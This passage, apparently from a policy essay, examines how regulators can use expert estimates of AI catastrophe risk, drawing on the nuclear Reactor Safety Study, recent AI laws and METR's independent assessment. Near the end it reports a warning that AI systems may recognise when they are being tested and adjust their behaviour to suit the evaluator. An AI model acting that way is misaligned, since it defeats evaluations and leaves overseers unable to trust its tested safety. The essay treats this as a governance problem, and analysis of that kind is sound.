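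Neither estimate came from a panel whose members had studied the same evidence, stated their extreme values first and defended their reasoning to people who disagreed. As reasons, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and Christiano described a detailed scenario. But a reviewer could not trace the steps from those reasons to 10% and see which one to dispute. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a "wild guess".

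The estimators' interests don't tell an agency much about which way their estimates are biased, and it can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction. Some people thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, and others thought it was a way to promote Anthropic before it sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Comparisons with other figures can also mislead. Nolan described the 10% median from an AI Impacts survey question as close to Hubinger's estimate, but that question had no time limit and also covered severe disempowerment. Hubinger gave at least as high a probability to a narrower event over a much shorter period, so he is considerably more worried than the typical respondent.

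His estimate also concerned future systems. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported that he rated the risk from existing models as "low". An official deciding whether to allow a current model on the market would misuse the 10% by applying it to that model.

Axios pointed out that researchers may use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as a safety warning, as if an aircraft maker had announced the odds of a crash. An official who quotes such a figure should also give the range of other informed estimates, as the NRC's 1979 rule required its staff to do when they compared reactors with other dangers.

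Even so, warnings from named people who know how a company builds its systems are reason enough for an agency to demand documents or convene a panel. When Udall asked for a review of the Reactor Safety Study, he had no rival probability, only a complaint that the claims went beyond the evidence.

### What the law asks developers to calculate

The main rules that now apply to AI developers don't require them to publish a numerical probability of catastrophe. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, including loss of control. They may express the result as a probability distribution or as a score such as "moderate", so two companies could report the same danger in forms that can't be compared directly.

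California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model, but they don't have to attach a probability.

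SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, although it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A similar rule might have made the NRC more careful in 1975, but it probably would not have made the one-in-five-billion estimate illegal, since the agency apparently believed it.

The newer state laws follow the same pattern. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers,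 starting in 2028.

Not requiring a number is defensible for now. If the law required one, companies would produce it, and officials might quote it without its assumptions, as they did with nuclear accident estimates in 1975. But a word like "low" can hide a disagreement that a number would expose, because one reviewer may take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. An agency could require the word, a numerical range and the reasons, and forbid approval based on the range alone.

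### Who checks the claims

The 1978 review group had some advantages that AI reviewers often lack. The group heard testimony from supporters and opponents, and the regulator that appointed it published its criticisms in full. Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the result.

Most outside reviews of AI developers depend more heavily on the company. Signatories to the EU code must bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to use any.

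Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The estimate of improvement speed is more useful than an estimate of the chance of extinction, because another evaluator with the same data could repeat the measurement.

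Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave outsiders in much the same position as readers of the Reactor Safety Study who could not follow the calculations. A regulator with secure access could check the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusion. Nuclear inspectors already work with companies' confidential information.

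An auditor may confirm that a company followed its own framework without judging whether the framework's thresholds are sensible. In 1978, NRC staff surveyed how often decisions had relied on the Reactor Safety Study, but only a technical review could find the errors in the study.

### What AI estimates can support

An agency can apply the approach of the 1979 instructions to AI by asking what each use requires of a number.

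| Use | What the estimate has to get right | Present AI risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking hazards | Which danger is greater | Sometimes good enough |
| Directing research | Which unknown matters most to the decision | Good enough |
| Justifying a precaution | Whether the risk is above the level at which the measure pays | Good enough for cheap measures |
| Declaring a system safe | Whether the total risk from every route is below a limit | Not good enough |

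Forecasters can agree on how dangers rank even when they disagree about the probabilities, but the ranking can depend on the outcome being forecast. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists differed eightfold on the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. Yet in both groups, the median probability was about five times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, although the specialists' AI and nuclear figures came from different groups of specialists. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first and the specialists ranked AI first. An agency therefore has to decide which outcome it wants to prevent before it ranks the dangers.

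An estimate can direct research even if its total is badly wrong. Suppose a panel divides a catastrophe into three steps. Its members put the chance of the first at 40 to 60%, the second at 15 to 25%, and the third at 1 to 50%. The third step accounts for nearly all the disagreement about the total, so the agency should pay for tests of that step first. If the panel has left out a route to the catastrophe, the research plan will probably leave it out too, so some money should go to people who look for missing routes.

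To justify a precaution, regulators need evidence that the risk is above the break-even level, which rises with the precaution's cost. The safeguard in the earlier example would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. If it cost $1 billion, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 5,000, so Hubinger's 10% could be 500 times too high before the safeguard stopped being worthwhile. If it cost $100 billion, the break-even probability would be 2%, and an estimate only five times too high could lead to the wrong decision. Incident reporting and better isolation of test systems are closer to the $1 billion case, while a long halt to AI development is closer to the $100 billion case or beyond it. Opponents such as Narayanan and Kapoor have a much stronger objection to using loose personal estimates for the more expensive measures.

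A claim of safety is harder to support than a case for precaution because it has to cover every route to disaster. An overlooked route can only add to the total risk, so it can invalidate a claim that the risk is below a limit but can't weaken a case for precaution. Von Hippel had this worry even about reactors, whose parts engineers had designed and could inspect.

AI adds another difficulty because an AI system, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it is being tested. Christiano warned in a lecture that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

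The same standard has to apply to reassuring estimates. Hubinger's "low" estimate for existing models had no more public elicitation behind it than his 10% estimate for future ones, so a regulator who dismisses the 10% as a personal guess can't accept the "low" as a finding of safety. A developer can still show that a particular model failed to complete certain dangerous tasks under stated conditions, and an agency can approve a limited use on that basis. The approval should state those conditions and lapse if they change, and it should not be presented as proof that the risk of catastrophe is below some figure.
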